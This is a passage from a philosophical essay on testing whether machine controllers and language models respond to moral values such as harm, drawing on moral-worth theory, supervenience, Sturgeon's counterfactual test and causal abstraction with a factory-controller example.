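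Cunningham proposes that the person has to know how to respond to reasons of the relevant kind. This doesn't require perfection, just as someone can know how to ride a bicycle and still fall off on rough ground. It also doesn't require believing that the act is right. Cunningham describes a painter who makes beautiful portraits but insists that only paintings of nature can be beautiful. Despite his theory, the beauty of his portraits is no accident. Similarly, a more reflective Huck might decide that Jim's personhood is a decisive reason to help him, but not a moral one. This Huck deserves credit because he gives the reason its proper weight and only mislabels it. Arpaly's Huck doesn't deserve credit, because he treats Jim's personhood as less important than Miss Watson's property.

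These philosophers were writing about people. If we apply their accounts to the factory anyway, they divide up the controllers as follows:

| Account | What the act must come from | Arpaly's Huck | Controllers that might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly, Markovits | The features that make it right | Not an accident | B, C and D, if a controller can act for reasons at all |
| Sliwa | Concern for what is right, and knowledge that this act is right | Accident | E, if it has such concern and knowledge |
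| Singh | Moral reasons, taken as such | Accident | E, if it treats harm as a moral reason |
| Cunningham | Know-how with reasons of that kind | Accident | E, if it weighs harms competently |

### Normal circumstances

Singh denies that the link between a person's motive and the rightness of the act consists in what would happen in other situations, since the grocer could be extremely reliable and still deserve no credit. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, thinks Arpaly's condition still needs a counterfactual addition, so that people deserve credit if they do the right thing for the right reasons and would also do so in a range of other circumstances. The wider the range, the more credit they deserve.

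Fearnley considers what a person would do in normal circumstances. Something can be normal because it usually happens, as rain does in a Scottish winter, or because it is supposed to happen, as when people keep their promises. A more obvious choice would be nearby circumstances, those that differ least from the actual ones, but Fearnley argues against this with the case of Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity. If she had tripped at the start and broken her ankle, she wouldn't have run. Very little would have had to change for that to happen, perhaps only the position of a shoelace, but we learn nothing from it about why she ran. Runners don't normally break an ankle at the start line, so we can ignore that case. It is relevant, though, whether she would still have run without her favourite top. Fearnley doesn't say exactly how many normal circumstances a person has to pass, and doubts that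 a precise number is possible.

Fearnley counts only situations in which the act would still be right. This test keeps something like Nozick's condition about mandatory acts and drops the one about permission. The philosopher Jessica Isserow describes parents who make great sacrifices for their children and would go on favouring them even when that was wrong. These parents fail Nozick's condition about permission but can pass Fearnley's test.

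Success in normal circumstances doesn't rule out reliance on a cue, however. In a factory where the foreman always gives injured workers a vest, A does well in every normal situation. Only the requirement to act for the right reasons excludes A, and no number of normal situations can show whether A meets that requirement, so a tester would have to create an abnormal one.

### How counterfactuals mislead

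A system can also respond to a value on a particular occasion without tracking it. This can happen when an act is overdetermined, meaning that two motives are each enough to produce it. Fearnley describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career. Barbara Herman's test is to set the motives against each other. Suppose the newspapers are about to call the politician a hypocrite for volunteering, because her welfare cuts drove people to the food bank. If she stays at home, that suggests her concern for the poor was too weak to count. Benjamin Ferguson points out that one could instead remove the career motive and see whether she still goes.

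The two tests can disagree, since her concern might be enough to make her go without a career motive, but not if going would bring bad publicity. Fearnley prefers to oppose the career motive, because the politician treats her career as a reason, and that reason could just as well have counted against going. This may be the right test of whether she deserves praise. But removing the motive seems a better test of whether she responds to other people's suffering, because opposing it measures how strong her response is and could miss a weak one.

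Changing one feature at a time can be even more misleading. Suppose a controller has an injury detector and a vest detector, and either one can stop the machine. An injured worker in a vest sets off both, so the machine would still stop without the vest or without the injury. A tester who made only these two changes might conclude that the controller ignores both features.

Backup causes create a similar problem. Suppose that when Suzy broke the window, Billy had been standing by with a rock instead of tying his shoes. Her throw broke the window, but it would have broken even without her throw. Nozick's man who would otherwise have acted from habit and a controller whose vest detector takes over only when its injury detector is inactive are both cases of this kind. Trained networks can contain backup components too. Holding the mechanism fixed solves this problem, as long as the tester can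 tell which mechanism was operating.

Something can also mask a disposition, stopping it from showing while leaving it intact. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if dropped. If a maintenance switch disconnects both of D's outputs, the machine will keep running when somebody gets hurt, even though D's harm state still works. In Fearnley's example, Lola is about to donate a £500 bonus when part of her ceiling falls in and kills her. She never gives the money, but this isn't evidence that she didn't care about the people it would have helped.

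Even when nothing masks a disposition, its effect depends on what competes with it. In another version of the example, Lola's desire to help has a strength of 40 and nothing opposes it. Her colleague Kirke has a desire to help of strength 50 and a desire to keep the money of strength 49. Both donate. If keeping the money became two points more attractive, Kirke would keep his and Lola would still donate hers, even though his desire to help is stronger. A test that only counted donations would wrongly rank Lola's desire to help above Kirke's.

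The opposite error is also possible, since the right counterfactuals can hold because of luck in the environment. In an example from Cunningham, Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes to help. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so she has no reason to help. But another housemate, Tom, thinks it would be funny to make her decision correct, and shoots John with a pellet gun before she arrives. Tom is always at home and always does this, so Daisy would reliably turn out to be right, but only by luck. Cunningham uses the case to argue against defining a proper response as the product of a reliable disposition, and proposes instead that someone who really exercises know-how succeeds by doing so. This account handles Daisy's case correctly, but it is little help to a tester, who has to decide whether a given success came from know-how or from interference like Tom's.

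Fearnley describes counterfactuals as a tool for measuring how robust a motive is, and holds that their truth is not itself what gives an act moral worth. Similarly, we think that tracking harm is evidence that a system responds to harm, but is not itself what makes the system responsive. The evidence is stronger when the tester has ruled out helpful foremen, backups and masks.

### Responding without deserving credit

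Much of what the stricter accounts require matters for whether someone deserves credit, not for whether they respond to a value. Singh imagines a surgeon, Jack, who cuts open a snakebite to save a stranger's life. Jack is interested in saving lives the way someone else might be interested in draining wounds, and sees nothing morally important about it. Singh says that Jack deserves no credit for doing the right thing. That may be true, but Jack didn't save the stranger by accident. He acted because the stranger would otherwise have died, and he would presumably do so again. This seems enough to count as responding to the danger the stranger was in.

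People can also deserve different amounts of credit for acting for the same reason. Arpaly describes a woman who is woken on a Sunday morning by a call from a charity, thinks "why not?" and donates because her credit card is within reach. She deserves little praise because her concern is shallow. Arpaly still sees no reason to doubt that the woman acts for moral reasons, just as someone who asks for milk instead of cream with her chocolate cake may be doing it for her health.

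Mark Rowlands draws a similar distinction for animals in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). He calls a being a moral subject if moral reasons at least sometimes motivate it to act, and a moral agent if it is responsible for what it does. A dog could be a moral subject without being a moral agent. Rowlands thinks a dog qualifies as a moral subject if a reliable mechanism makes it sensitive to what is good or bad about situations, and if we can assess this sensitivity as correct or mistaken. The dog doesn't have to reflect on its motives.

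Susana Monsó argues in *Empathy and morality in behaviour readers* (2015) that an animal could care about another's suffering and act morally without understanding that others have minds. She considers an animal that notices only behaviour, such as whimpering or cowering, and never attributes mental states to others. Seeing another animal's distress could still distress it, and this feeling could be directed at the other animal and move it to help. If she is right, the case for morality in animals doesn't depend on showing that they read minds.

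A whimper, however, is only a sign of pain, like a grimace. If following signs always disqualified a response, neither Monsó's animal nor anyone else would respond to the suffering of others, since we all learn of others' pain through its effects. So we have to allow some responses that reach the constituting features through their effects. That makes it harder to say what is wrong with A when the foreman hands out vests, because the vest is also an effect of the injury. The difference may be one of degree. Pain produces whimpering without anyone's cooperation, in many animals and many places, whereas the vest depends on one foreman's policy. The case that the animal responds to suffering would also be stronger if it stopped responding once it discovered that the whimpering came from a loudspeaker.

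### Machines

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks how artificial systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns. Railton defines this sensitivity as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. This definition doesn't require feelings like ours. In Railton's analogy, a translation program could render "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "snows of previous years" without feeling nostalgia. Similarly, a machine could model what people want and give their goals weight in its decisions without sharing their emotions. Corporations already make commitments and hold themselves to norms, though they have no unified consciousness.

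The definition mentions reliability, but a reliable vest detector doesn't meet it, because a vest is not an ethically relevant feature. D meets the definition only in a very small domain.

Railton also suggests that this sensitivity may come from general learning, without any special moral module. Children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason, although nobody has taught them to. Railton infers that it might be hard to remove ethical responsiveness from a generally intelligent machine without damaging its other abilities. One piece of evidence is that psychopaths tend to have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. Railton calls this evidence suggestive, which seems fair, since the same disorder could impair both ethical responsiveness and these other abilities in people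 even if the two are not connected in machines.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, sets a higher standard, because the subject is moral agency, which includes responsibility. Among other things, a moral agent has to possess moral concepts and be responsive to moral reasons. Semler divides this responsiveness into three capacities:

- noticing morally relevant features as morally relevant;
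- recognising them as reasons for or against acting;
- controlling one's decisions so that they would have been different if the reasons had been different.

Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He could notice that the injury matters morally without counting it against the short route. He would then have the first capacity, recognizing what is morally relevant, but not the second, treating it as a reason. Tracking belongs to the third capacity, so for Semler it is only part of responding to moral reasons. D has a limited version of it, but doesn't treat anything as morally relevant or as a reason.

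Semler argues that none of these capacities requires consciousness. Carissa Véliz holds that an agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons, and that algorithms can't. Semler replies that feelings often guide people's moral decisions but also mislead them, and that people sometimes follow an argument without feeling its force. If we learned that somebody had made many careful moral decisions without any feelings behind them, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to the reasons. This is persuasive about responsiveness, but it is less clear that such a person could be fully responsible, though Semler thinks she could.

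Robert Sparrow is more sceptical. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone who might face a similar situation, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. He concludes that machines could at best offer a shallow imitation of ethics. If Sparrow is right, we shouldn't treat a chatbot's advice on whether to move a dying parent into a nursing home like advice from a friend who once faced the same choice. But his argument is about what it takes to have a dilemma or to speak with moral authority, and a controller that could do neither could still stop a machine because somebody's hand is caught in it.

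## How can a value be changed in a test if natural features fix it?

A tester cannot remove the harm from a situation and leave everything else as it was, which would be the ideal way to find out whether a controller responds to harm. Making an accident harmless means, for example, getting the worker's hand out of the machine, and that changes a natural feature, the hand's position. If the controller stops the machine when the hand is inside and lets it run when the hand is out, it might be responding to the harm or only to the hand's position.

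### No difference in value without a natural difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Suppose a second embezzlement matches the first in how much the manager took, how he took it, what he spent it on and everything that followed. It seems impossible for the second to be right if the first was wrong. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that two situations can't differ in value unless they differ in some natural way.

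Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, give a standard formal version. For every moral property *F*, if a thing *x* has *F*, then there is a natural property *G* such that

*Gx* and □(for every *y*, if *Gy* then *Fy*),

where □ means "necessarily". *G* may be very complicated. The conditional runs only from *G* to *F*, so other natural properties can guarantee *F* as well. In the factory, being injured guarantees harm and so does being trapped, but harm doesn't guarantee either one.

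Some philosophers reject this strong version. Many of them still think that natural features fix values, but only given moral laws that could in principle have been different. Experimenters can't change moral laws, so on this view they still can't change a value while keeping all the natural features the same.

Supervenience means that values and natural features vary together, but it doesn't explain why. Fogal and Risberg add that natural facts explain particular moral facts without causing them. A barn may be red because the farmer painted it yesterday, which is a cause. It is also red because it is crimson, which is what makes it red now. A crushed finger makes an accident bad in this second way. The badness doesn't come after the injury, as a scream does, so an experimenter has no process between them to interrupt.

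Changing the harm also changes the injury, which has its own route to the output through the injury detector. This conflicts with the usual rule for interventions, that any effect on the output must come through the variable the experimenter set. In 2015, the philosopher James Woodward proposed relaxing the rule so that setting a supervening variable may also change the features that fix it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues, citing Baumgartner and Casini, that it is illegitimate to relax the rule only so that supervening variables can count as causes, and calls for a clear account of how to intervene on them first.

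### The burning cat

Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* raises a similar doubt about people. In his example, you come round a corner, see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and see at once that this is wrong. Harman compares you to a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain the physicist's thought by supposing that a proton really went past. But the burning cat and your moral sensibility, which may come from your upbringing, seem to be enough to explain your judgment, whether or not burning the cat really is wrong. Harman says that even if the children did it "because it is wrong", they were moved by their belief that it was wrong.

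Nicholas Sturgeon answered with a counterfactual test, which a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. If the wrongness were irrelevant to your judgement, you would have made the same judgement even if the children had not been acting wrongly. Sturgeon distinguishes two readings of "had they not been acting wrongly", and whether you would have made the same judgement depends on which reading we use.

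On the more natural reading, the children would have been doing something else, such as giving the cat a bath, and you probably wouldn't have thought it wrong. Sturgeon treats slavery the same way. If slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly. Historians sometimes make claims like this, and *Moral Explanations* gives the example "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise".

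On the other reading, the fire and the cat's pain are exactly as before, but the act isn't wrong. Sturgeon grants that you might still have judged it wrong, but he replies that if this counts against moral facts, it also counts against protons. If physics were so badly mistaken that vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have thought she saw one.

Only the natural reading describes something a tester could do. Nozick made a similar choice when he excluded changes in morality itself. A judgement can also fail the test on this reading, so the test is worth running. Sturgeon imagines someone who hates children and thinks that any children having fun must be doing something wrong. That person would have condemned the bath too, so the wrongness does not help explain the judgement.

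But the natural reading is too lenient for our purposes, because it tests only what happens when a harm goes away, not what happens when another harm replaces it. Suppose a worker is injured but not trapped. If the worker had not been harmed, there would have been no injury, and Controller B would have left the machine running. B therefore passes, even though it doesn't respond to trapped workers.

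### Do natural features do all the explaining?

Harman's side also objects that whenever a moral explanation seems plausible, a natural explanation looks just as good. Hitler gave his orders because of what he believed and wanted, and calling him depraved seems to add nothing. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved. The two explanations therefore don't compete, just as "it's crimson" and "it's red" don't compete as descriptions of the barn. That seems right, but it doesn't yet give us a reason to mention the depravity.

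In *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety of Moral Realism?*, Field (2010) thinks Harman wins this exchange and considers whether "program explanation" could save Sturgeon's argument. A property programs for an effect if its presence ensures that some more detailed property will bring the effect about. For example, when a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature ensures that some molecules or other will. Perhaps depravity similarly ensures that a person has some beliefs and desires that lead to atrocities.

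Field argues that this doesn't establish that moral properties exist. Someone who knew all the lower-level facts, and the context in which we assess the counterfactual, could explain why the counterfactual is true without mentioning anything moral. Field may be right, but testers have a more modest problem. They don't know everything about the system, and they want to know which description of an input predicts what the system will do with other inputs.

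### Yablo's bird

Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon called Sophie addresses that problem. As described in *Proportionality* (2021), Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, because she would have pecked at a crimson target too. Yablo says that redness is more proportional to the pecking, meaning that it includes the detail that made a difference and leaves out the rest. He also says that the scarlet colour didn't cause the pecking, but testing requires only that "red" is the better description.

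A pigeon that had learned to peck only at scarlet would have pecked at the same target, but "red" would be too broad a description of what it responds to. We can't tell the two birds apart until we show them another shade of red.

B and C are like these two birds. B and C both stop the machine for an injured worker, but only C also stops it for a trapped one. So "injury" is the right description of what B responds to, but it is too narrow for C. "Harm" can therefore be the better description of what causes C's output, even though C has no internal state for harm.

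There is a limit to what this argument shows. Someone with a complete list of the shades Sophie pecks at could predict her behaviour perfectly without using the word "red". Proportionality allows us to use the coarse description but doesn't force us to. In the factory the complete list has two items, so little depends on the choice. With a chatbot nobody has a complete list, and "it responds to harm" makes predictions about harms that nobody has listed. (Shades of red also look alike, and it is a separate question whether different harms have anything similar in common.)

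### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the relation between coarse and detailed descriptions exact. A causal model consists of variables and rules for how they depend on one another. Take a detailed model *L* and a coarse model *U*. A mapping τ translates each setting of the detailed variables into a setting of the coarse ones, and a second mapping ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *U*. *U* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that we allow on *L*,

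τ(result of *i* in *L*) = result of ω(*i*) in *U*.

The consistency condition, in the terms of *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), is that intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

We need an abstraction that merges several detailed variables into one coarse variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory as a basis for studying neural networks, breaks this kind of abstraction into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the factory example, we drop the vest, merge injury and entrapment into one variable with four values, and then merge the three values that involve harm into one.

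Write *i* = 1 if the worker is injured, *t* = 1 if the worker is trapped, and *s* = 1 if the machine stops. (The call for help always goes with stopping, so we can leave it out.) The mapping sets harm, *h*, to 1 if *i* or *t* is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The coarse model has a single rule, *s* = *h*. The tester can set the worker's condition in four ways:

| *i* | *t* | *h* | Coarse model: *s* = *h* | Controller B: *s* = *i* | Controller C: *s* = *i* or *t* |
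|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the tester traps the worker without injuring them. C stops the machine, so the result translates as "harm, stopped". If we translate the intervention first, it becomes "set harm to 1", and the coarse model also gives "harm, stopped". The results match in all four rows, so the coarse model is an abstraction of C.

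B fails in the third row, and no other coarse rule would fix this. Any rule that takes *h* to *s* must give the same *s* whenever *h* = 1, but B stops the machine for an injured worker and not for one who is only trapped. B does have an abstraction, but its coarse variable is injury rather than harm.

Some interventions on detailed variables don't correspond to any intervention on the coarse variable. If the tester sets *i* to 0 and leaves *t* alone, whether harm is present still depends on whether the worker is trapped, so the tester has to set both *i* and *t*. *Neural Causal Abstractions* describes the same difficulty for a coarse variable built from two detailed ones.

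The opposite problem is that some coarse interventions make no sense. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) points out that this happens when coarse variables are not logically independent. If our coarse model contained both harm and injury, it would permit an intervention that makes the worker injured but unharmed, which supervenience rules out. We avoid this by keeping injury in the detailed model and harm in the coarse one. Changing the injury is then one way of changing the harm, not a separate change made at the same time. But a tester can and should hold the vest fixed while changing the harm, because otherwise the vest might explain the result.

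Real values may not separate so neatly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this kind of abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic one, and defines it so that each detailed variable belongs to at most one coarse variable. But a false label on a medicine bottle could help make a sale both dishonest and dangerous. A tester who wanted separate variables for dishonesty and danger would have to find other cases where only one is present, such as a lie about a birthday gift.

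The condition is also easy to satisfy by cheating. If a tester first watched what Controller A did and then classified every situation in which it stopped the machine as "harm", A would pass perfectly. To avoid this, the tester has to choose the mapping without looking at the outputs. (Researchers also apply causal abstraction to what happens inside networks, where they face a similar temptation.)

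### A parallel dispute about discrimination

People who study discrimination have debated the same difficulty. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram with one arrow from sex to admission and a second route through choice of department. We isolate the direct effect by imagining making everyone apply to the mathematics department and then changing only the applicant's sex.

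The calculation assumes modularity, which means each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that we could alter without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for social categories. Their main analogy is religion. Suppose we draw "Catholic" as one variable and "attends Sunday Mass" as another. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. This is absurd because such practices are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, we can't study a hydrogen atom's effect on water by removing it from a water molecule, because what remains is a hydroxide ion.

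Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can easily imagine one Catholic who never goes to Mass, but their objection is about the category. They argue that sex, as a social category, is similarly made up partly of facts that the diagram treats as effects of sex, such as mathematics being seen as a male subject. If so, nobody can intervene on the category separately from the facts that make it up.

Researchers can get around this by studying how people respond to perceived race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant approach in research on the causal effects of race. But the approach leaves open what people perceive when they perceive race. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) argues that no experimental design lets researchers avoid assumptions about what race is and what makes discrimination wrong.

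Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard reply with two-level models. Race is a variable in the coarse model, and the features that constitute it are variables in the detailed one. The link between the levels is a mapping rather than a causal arrow, so nobody has to change race while holding its constituents fixed. The mapping also makes explicit what the modeller thinks race consists in, so critics can challenge it on factual or moral grounds.

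We think this reply shows that a category can be a cause even if other features constitute it. It doesn't settle which features constitute it. Holding the choice of department fixed, by making everyone apply to mathematics, is legitimate if that choice is only an effect of sex as a social category, but if the choice partly constitutes the category, holding it fixed removes part of what we wanted to study.

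Much of this carries over to values. The two-level model works for harm and injury, as the factory example showed, and the difficulty about what to include arises there too. Suppose an injured worker loses two weeks' wages. The loss might be part of the harm or only a result of it. If it is part of the harm, a tester who compares two accidents with equal losses of wages has unintentionally held some of the harm fixed.

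The objection about social meaning applies less well to harm. A crushed finger hurts whatever people think about it, so a tester can add or remove this harm in one case without changing what counts as harm in other cases. Disrespect is closer to the religious example, because keeping a hat on in church is disrespectful only where the custom is to take it off. A tester who edits the hat out of one story can study responses to disrespect under the existing custom, but not what would happen if the custom changed.

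Another difference is that historians and sociologists can find out a good deal about what race consists in, but it is at least partly a moral question whether lost wages are part of a harm, or whether being locked in a room for a minute is a harm at all.

### A test in two parts

The consistency condition requires the output to depend only on harm, and not on which kind of harm it is. That isn't quite enough, because a controller that stops the machine in every situation meets it too, with the coarse rule "always stop". We also need the output to be different when harm is absent. Write *h*(*x*) for whether situation *x* involves harm and *r*(*x*) for the system's response to it. For any two situations *x* and *y*:

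- **Change:** if *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*y*), then *r*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*y*).
- **Stay:** if *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*), then *r*(*x*) = *r*(*y*).

The response should change when the value changes, whichever feature changes it, and should stay the same when features change but the value doesn't.

There are 28 ways to pair up the factory's eight situations, six of which involve harm. In 12 pairs, one situation involves harm and the other doesn't. In the other 16, both do or neither does. We can add two devices for comparison, a controller that always stops the machine and a logger that prints a full description of whatever it sees:

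| System | Pairs passed when harm changes (of 12) | Pairs passed when harm stays the same (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| A (vest) | 6 | 6 |
| B (injury) | 8 | 8 |
| C and D (injury or entrapment) | 12 | 16 |
| Always stops | 0 | 16 |
| Logger | 12 | 0 |

The logger's output changes whenever harm changes only because it changes whenever anything changes. The controller that always stops is like the person who hates children. The test needs both of its parts.

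The choice of pairs matters as much as the number of pairs. If a tester compared an injured worker with an unharmed one and kept the vest the same, B would always pass. B fails when the tester compares an unharmed worker with one who is trapped but not injured, or a trapped worker with an injured one. The tester therefore has to use each constituting feature in turn to change the value, and also has to swap one constituting feature for another.

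If the second part is applied strictly, some good responses would count as failures. An injured worker may need an ambulance, and a trapped worker may need a fire crew with cutting equipment. A controller should call the right service in each case, so it would give different outputs for two kinds of harm. The tester can apply the mapping to outputs as well, so that both calls count as "calls for help". A chatbot should probably say different things to someone planning a fraud and someone planning a beating, but it should refuse to help either of them. The part of the response that depends on the value alone should stay the same, and the tester has to decide in advance which part that is.

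Harm also comes in degrees. A worker who is injured and trapped is usually worse off than one who is only trapped, and should get a more urgent response. If the tester wants to measure urgency, those two situations count as a pair in which the value changes. Other values can matter too, as when a sudden stop would endanger a second worker. To test the response to one value, the tester should keep the others the same.

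### Who decides which features count?

To sort the pairs, we had to know which situations involve harm, and in the factory we stipulated it. Another tester might think that being trapped without injury is a nuisance, not a harm. The same 28 pairs would then divide into 16 in which harm changes and 12 in which it doesn't. B would pass all of them, but C would pass only 8 of the 16 and 8 of the 12, because it also stops the machine for people who are trapped but uninjured. The two testers would disagree about which controller responds to harm, even though the controllers haven't changed.

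Supervenience means only that some natural features fix the value, so it can't settle their disagreement. We need something like a moral principle to identify which features do. Fogal and Risberg think such principles help explain why particular acts are wrong, whereas Selim Berker thinks they only summarise the explanations. A tester needs a principle either way, and a plausible one can be badly wrong.

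In an example from Harman, a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and it seems right to save the five. This supports the principle that one death is always better than five. But by the same principle, the doctor should cut up a healthy patient and use his organs to save five people. A tester who relied on the principle would group the two cases together as ones in which sacrificing one person is right, and would mark a system down for refusing to kill the healthy patient, though most people would say the system was right.

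A system may therefore fail because it does not respond to the value, or because it does and the tester's list is wrong. It helps to start with cases on which nearly every moral view agrees, such as crushed fingers, and to report disputed cases separately for each view. If C fails the test for injury alone but passes perfectly for "injury or entrapment", that is some reason to think it is following a different view of harm rather than responding at random. But one could invent a "view of harm" to fit any behaviour, including A's, so the view also needs some independent support.

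The results are still useful when people disagree about morality. The claim "If harm consists in injury or entrapment, C's outputs depend on harm and B's don't" is true whoever is right about harm, so people who disagree about what harm is can still accept it.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, but they disagree about what those facts are like. Some think that goodness just is a natural property such as pleasantness. G. E. Moore thought that it was a simple, non-natural property that we know by intuition. This disagreement makes little difference to the test, because both sides can use the same pairs and expect the same results as long as they agree about which natural features make a situation good.

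Anti-realism, the denial that there are moral facts, changes what the results mean. Harman describes an extreme form in which nothing is good or bad, right or wrong. If that is true, there is no value for situations to differ in or for systems to respond to. The test would still measure whether a system responds to the features that people call harmful, which might be enough for a factory manager.

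On more moderate views, such as A. J. Ayer's emotivism, moral judgements express feelings or attitudes rather than describe facts. When we call burning the cat wrong, we express our disapproval of it. The test would then measure how well a system's responses match the attitudes of whoever wrote the list, and two testers with different attitudes could get different results without either being mistaken about a fact.

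Even so, an emotivist can accept the rule that created the original problem. The philosopher James Klagge distinguished supervenience as a claim about moral properties from supervenience as a claim about people's judgements. The second claim, which requires no moral facts, is that people make a mistake if they treat two situations as morally different while believing them alike in every underlying respect. An emotivist who condemned one embezzlement and approved of another that seemed exactly like it would be inconsistent, so an emotivist's list also has to base differences in value on natural differences.

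Emotivists have more trouble stating the test. "If the accident is bad, the controller should stop the machine" doesn't express disapproval of any accident, because it doesn't say that the accident is bad. So "bad" seems to mean something different in that sentence than in "the accident is bad", and if it does, we can't conclude from the two sentences that the controller should stop the machine. This is the Frege–Geach problem, which Field treats as the central objection to such views.

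Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism partly in response. Its more ambitious form allows that moral judgements can be true or false, but holds that moral truth is built from our attitudes. If it succeeds, a quasi-realist can say that C responds to the badness of accidents and B doesn't, and that the tester who left entrapment off the list made a mistake.

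## What do tests that change the input show?

The easiest way to find out what a controller responds to is to show it situations that never came up in training. The tester doesn't have to open the controller or understand its wiring. If an unhurt actor in an orange vest walks past the camera and the machine stops, the tester has learned something that a year of ordinary operation might not have shown.

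### Building the test

The tester first lists the constituting features (in the factory, injury and entrapment) and the possible cues (the vest). Outside the factory, the tester has to guess at the possible cues, and a test can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. If a controller reacts to the reflective strip on the vest, and every vest in the test has a strip, the tester will wrongly conclude that the controller reacts to the orange cloth.

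The next step is to choose the inputs. A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same injured worker with and without a vest. A full crossing includes every combination of the features. The factory has eight, and wrong outputs are in bold:

| Injured | Trapped | Vest | Harm | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | run | run | run |
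| no | no | yes | no | **stop** | run | run |
| yes | no | no | yes | **run** | stop | stop |
| yes | no | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| no | yes | no | yes | **run** | **run** | stop |
| no | yes | yes | yes | stop | **run** | stop |
| yes | yes | no | yes | **run** | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |

Controller A agrees with harm in 4 of the 8 situations, the number we would expect from tossing a coin. B agrees in 6, and C and D agree in all 8.

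A controller that always stops the machine would get the same score as B, 6 out of 8, because six of the situations involve harm. It is better to report results for harmful and harmless situations separately. B is right in 4 of the 6 harmful situations and both harmless ones, while the controller that always stops is right in all 6 harmful situations and neither harmless one.

The last step is to measure how much each feature changes the output on average. The crossing contains four minimal pairs for each feature. If we count "stop" as 1 and "run" as 0, adding a feature has these average effects:

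| Controller | Adding injury | Adding entrapment | Adding the vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding an injury changes what C does only when the worker was not trapped, because C already stops the machine when the worker is trapped. The figure of 0.5 therefore does not mean that C ignores half of all injuries. An unreliable injury detector could produce the same average, so the tester should also look at the individual pairs.

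The results also depend on the scene the test starts from. Removing one feature at a time from an accident can hide C's responses because the other feature still stops the machine, as with the controller that had both an injury detector and a vest detector. Adding features one at a time to a scene with an unharmed worker reveals those responses.

Full crossings avoid this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features give 1,024, and some may make no sense. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) crossed reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. It left out seven combinations as implausible. All seven involved an authority that lacks the standing to make rules, an idea that doesn't clearly apply to a club people join voluntarily.

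No crossing can distinguish C from D, because they always produce the same outputs. Tests of this kind can show which features a system responds to, but not whether it combines them in a single internal state.

### Rewriting a text changes more than one thing

Changing only one feature of a text is much harder than changing only one feature of a physical scene, such as whether an actor wears a vest. Suppose a tester asks a language model to rewrite a story so that a nurse tells a patient the truth instead of lying. The new version may also be shorter, more polite and free of spelling mistakes. If a second model then judges the nurse differently, the reason could be her honesty or any of these other changes.

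Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, the networks that score a language model's outputs during training. They wanted to know how much an attribute of a text, such as its sentiment or helpfulness, changes the score. For a reward model *R*, the average effect is

average effect = E[*R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0))],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are versions of the same text with and without the attribute, and E is the average over many texts. Nobody has both versions in a perfect form. One could simply compare texts that happen to have the attribute with texts that don't, but if the cheerful texts in the collection also contain fewer typos, the comparison mixes up cheerfulness and spelling.

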